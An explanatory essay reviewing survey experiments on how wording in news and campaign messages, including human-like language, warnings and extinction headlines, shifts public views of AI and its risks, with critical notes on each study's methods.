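With both technologies combined, the Bayes factor for AI's effect on society was 8.2. This means the results were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who began by thinking these equally likely would now be about 89% confident that the wording had no effect. The factor for loss of control was 7.1. Twelve of the 13 outcomes had factors above 3, and none reached 10. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

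These factors depend on the assumed standard deviation of half a point, which is large given that even the warnings lowered people's view of AI's effect on society by only 0.40 points. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with a curve half as wide, the number of language-model outcomes with moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human-like wording changes minds less than explicit warnings do, but much weaker evidence against a small effect.

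The experiment included the warnings to check that the method could detect a change in opinion. Without them, a critic could object that 38 minutes, the average time people took to complete the task, is too short for anyone to change their opinion of AI. There was strong evidence that people who read the warnings changed their minds on two of the 13 outcomes, becoming less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

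People who read the warnings may also have become more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the statements about control changed between the two sets of questions. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the much stronger claim that people may be unable to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect, but by only 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings, compared with an average of about 0.54 in the other four groups. Hou and colleagues don't report a test of that difference, but it is about as large as the warnings' effect on people's view of AI's place in society.

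Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the warnings led people to use more human-like language in their descriptions, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

The main result is that, in one sitting, the wording produced neither the excessive fear that Davis expected from human-like language nor the complacency that Shevlin expected from plainer language. Human-like wording also did not lead people to blame the software instead of its developers. Inie and Bender, who advise writers to avoid such language, had tested it with two colleagues in 2024, and Hou and colleagues note that it did not affect trust in that experiment either. But the packets in the new experiment were neutral explainers, so the result can't show how "plotted" or "went rogue" would affect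 readers of a report about a real break-in.

### Praise for a machine

Wording seems to have had a larger effect in a German experiment. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a short news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and the other risk. The article also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Readers then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

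The table shows how much higher trust was in each group than among people who read the risk article with neither description. The figures are for a reader with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust by almost half a point, but only in the article about risk. The article about progress produced nearly as much trust without any description, and adding one didn't raise it.

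This result doesn't contradict the American one, because "precise" and "objective" are complimentary as well as machine-like. These words gave readers of a worrying article a reason to trust the chatbot, so the experiment changed the content as well as the style.

In their second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 people read an article about AI and then talk to a chatbot. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm manner, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but didn't trust it more overall. Whether the article stressed progress or risk had no reliable direct effect on their ratings.

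### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that Lennard and others make about doom stories. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. Most lived in the United States, but half of those in the second experiment were British. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic threats from AI. A second group saw headlines about its present harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

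Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi measured "capability" by asking how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall.

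The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were smaller and less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
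| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would probably appear confirmed even if the headlines had no effect.

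Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes, even right after reading about extinction. Some of the small increases could come from reading any AI news, since the control group read none.

The exception in the second experiment deserves more attention than the paper's confident title suggests. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact if they occurred. The third experiment did not reproduce this drop, but it was not an exact replication. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind.

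Ratings are also an incomplete test of distraction, because someone can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, but front-page space and legislators' time are limited. A closer test would be to ask people to divide a fixed budget between the two problems, or to ask editors to choose between two stories.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like language and design, accepts the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from AI's immediate problems, but leaves open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers public and political attention. It concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, because attention to AI's immediate problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown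 alongside talk of extinction. This evidence is useful, but without a control group it cannot rule out that attention to present harms would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Which messages people choose

Campaigners want to know what would persuade people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

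Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The scores measure preference between messages, not changes of opinion. In a forced choice, some message has to come last, even if all 18 alarm the reader. Nobody recorded respondents' beliefs before and after they read the messages, or counted how many later signed a petition. A person can find a danger believable and still care more about a message on jobs, so the result is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which most people saw potential extinction as a good reason for restraint, and with the finding that headlines about extinction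 make it seem more plausible.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero, because people picked the other two as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report how existential risk would have scored without its worst message, so a better-written warning might have done less badly.

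They work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, and want public pressure over everyday harms to produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They suggest that people avoid messages about extinction because thinking about death is unpleasant, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how the event affected the audience's p(doom). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections and questions to him for another 35 minutes before the audience asked theirs. About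 180 people attended, and the researchers matched before-and-after surveys from 89 of them.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up only one range, from 40–60% to the next. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers don't show what they thought would actually happen.

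Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts respond differently, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it again.

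The study had no control group. Outside events are unlikely to explain a change in a single evening, but politeness might, since the audience had just spent an hour listening to someone who hoped to convince them. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. People who left early because they found the talk unconvincing would also be missing from the results. The audience was also unusual, since 93% of them agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares was also one of the two researchers who measured the talk's effect.

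### What is said and which word is used

In these experiments, content has usually had clearer effects than style. The American study of human-like wording allows the most direct comparison because it tested both. Readers' view of AI's effect on society fell by half a point after they read the warnings, relative to the average change in the other groups. Human-like wording changed it by less than 0.05 points. The comparison is imperfect because Hou and colleagues left the warnings unedited, and any human-like language in them could have added to their effect. The results still suggest that an editor worried about misleading readers should spend more time checking which facts are in a story than replacing "thinks" with "processes".

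None of these researchers compared "AGI", "superintelligence" and "advanced AI". That experiment would be harder to design, because the terms don't mean the same thing. If an article about a company's plans replaces "AGI" with "superintelligence", it makes a bigger claim about what the company wants to build. Readers who become more worried might be responding sensibly to that claim.

A researcher could reduce this problem by including the same definition in every version. One group would read that a company plans to build "AGI", another "superintelligence" and a third "advanced AI", each defined as a system that can do any office job as well as the person who does it now. If the groups still reacted differently, the name would be the cause. A second set of articles without the definition would show how much the definition helps, and would directly test the AP's advice to explain "AGI" whenever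 a source uses it.

A test using the government's new name would be even better controlled. Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", so researchers could take an agency's announcement about ordinary software and show half the readers one term and half the other, with no other changes.

### One sitting and many stories

Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair even if the participants don't represent the country, but it doesn't guarantee that other people would react the same way. Participants in the study by Hou and colleagues had a median age of 37, and 43% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 26% who were Republicans or leaned Republican. They were also unusually attentive because they earned $16.50 and had to pass a reading test after each article, whereas many people who see a news story read only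 the headline.

The reading test may also have made the randomly assigned groups slightly less similar. The language-model groups began with 200 people each, but the researchers dropped 38 from the group with plain wording and 25 from the group with human-like wording. The difference could be due to chance, but if the plain wording was harder to follow, the people who remained in that group may have been slightly better readers.

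Inattention can be a larger problem in paid surveys. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed 73.5% of participants in their first experiment, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data. Some participants may have had good reasons to answer similar questions identically. Others probably answered carelessly, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

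The biggest gap in the evidence is how long the effects last. The researchers questioned people in the same session as the reading, so they can't tell whether an effect lasted until the next day. A reader whose answer shifts by a quarter of a point after five headlines about extinction may shift back after reading five headlines on another topic.

Repeated exposure could make even a tiny effect important. Suppose each article with human-like wording raised a reader's fear of losing control by 0.03 points, too little for Hou and colleagues to have detected. If the effects added up, 20 articles would raise it by 0.6 points, more than the whole packet of warnings appears to have done. If each effect faded before the next article appeared, reading 20 articles would raise it no more than reading one. To find out which happens, researchers would have to send different versions of the same news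 to randomly chosen readers for months and keep asking them what they think.
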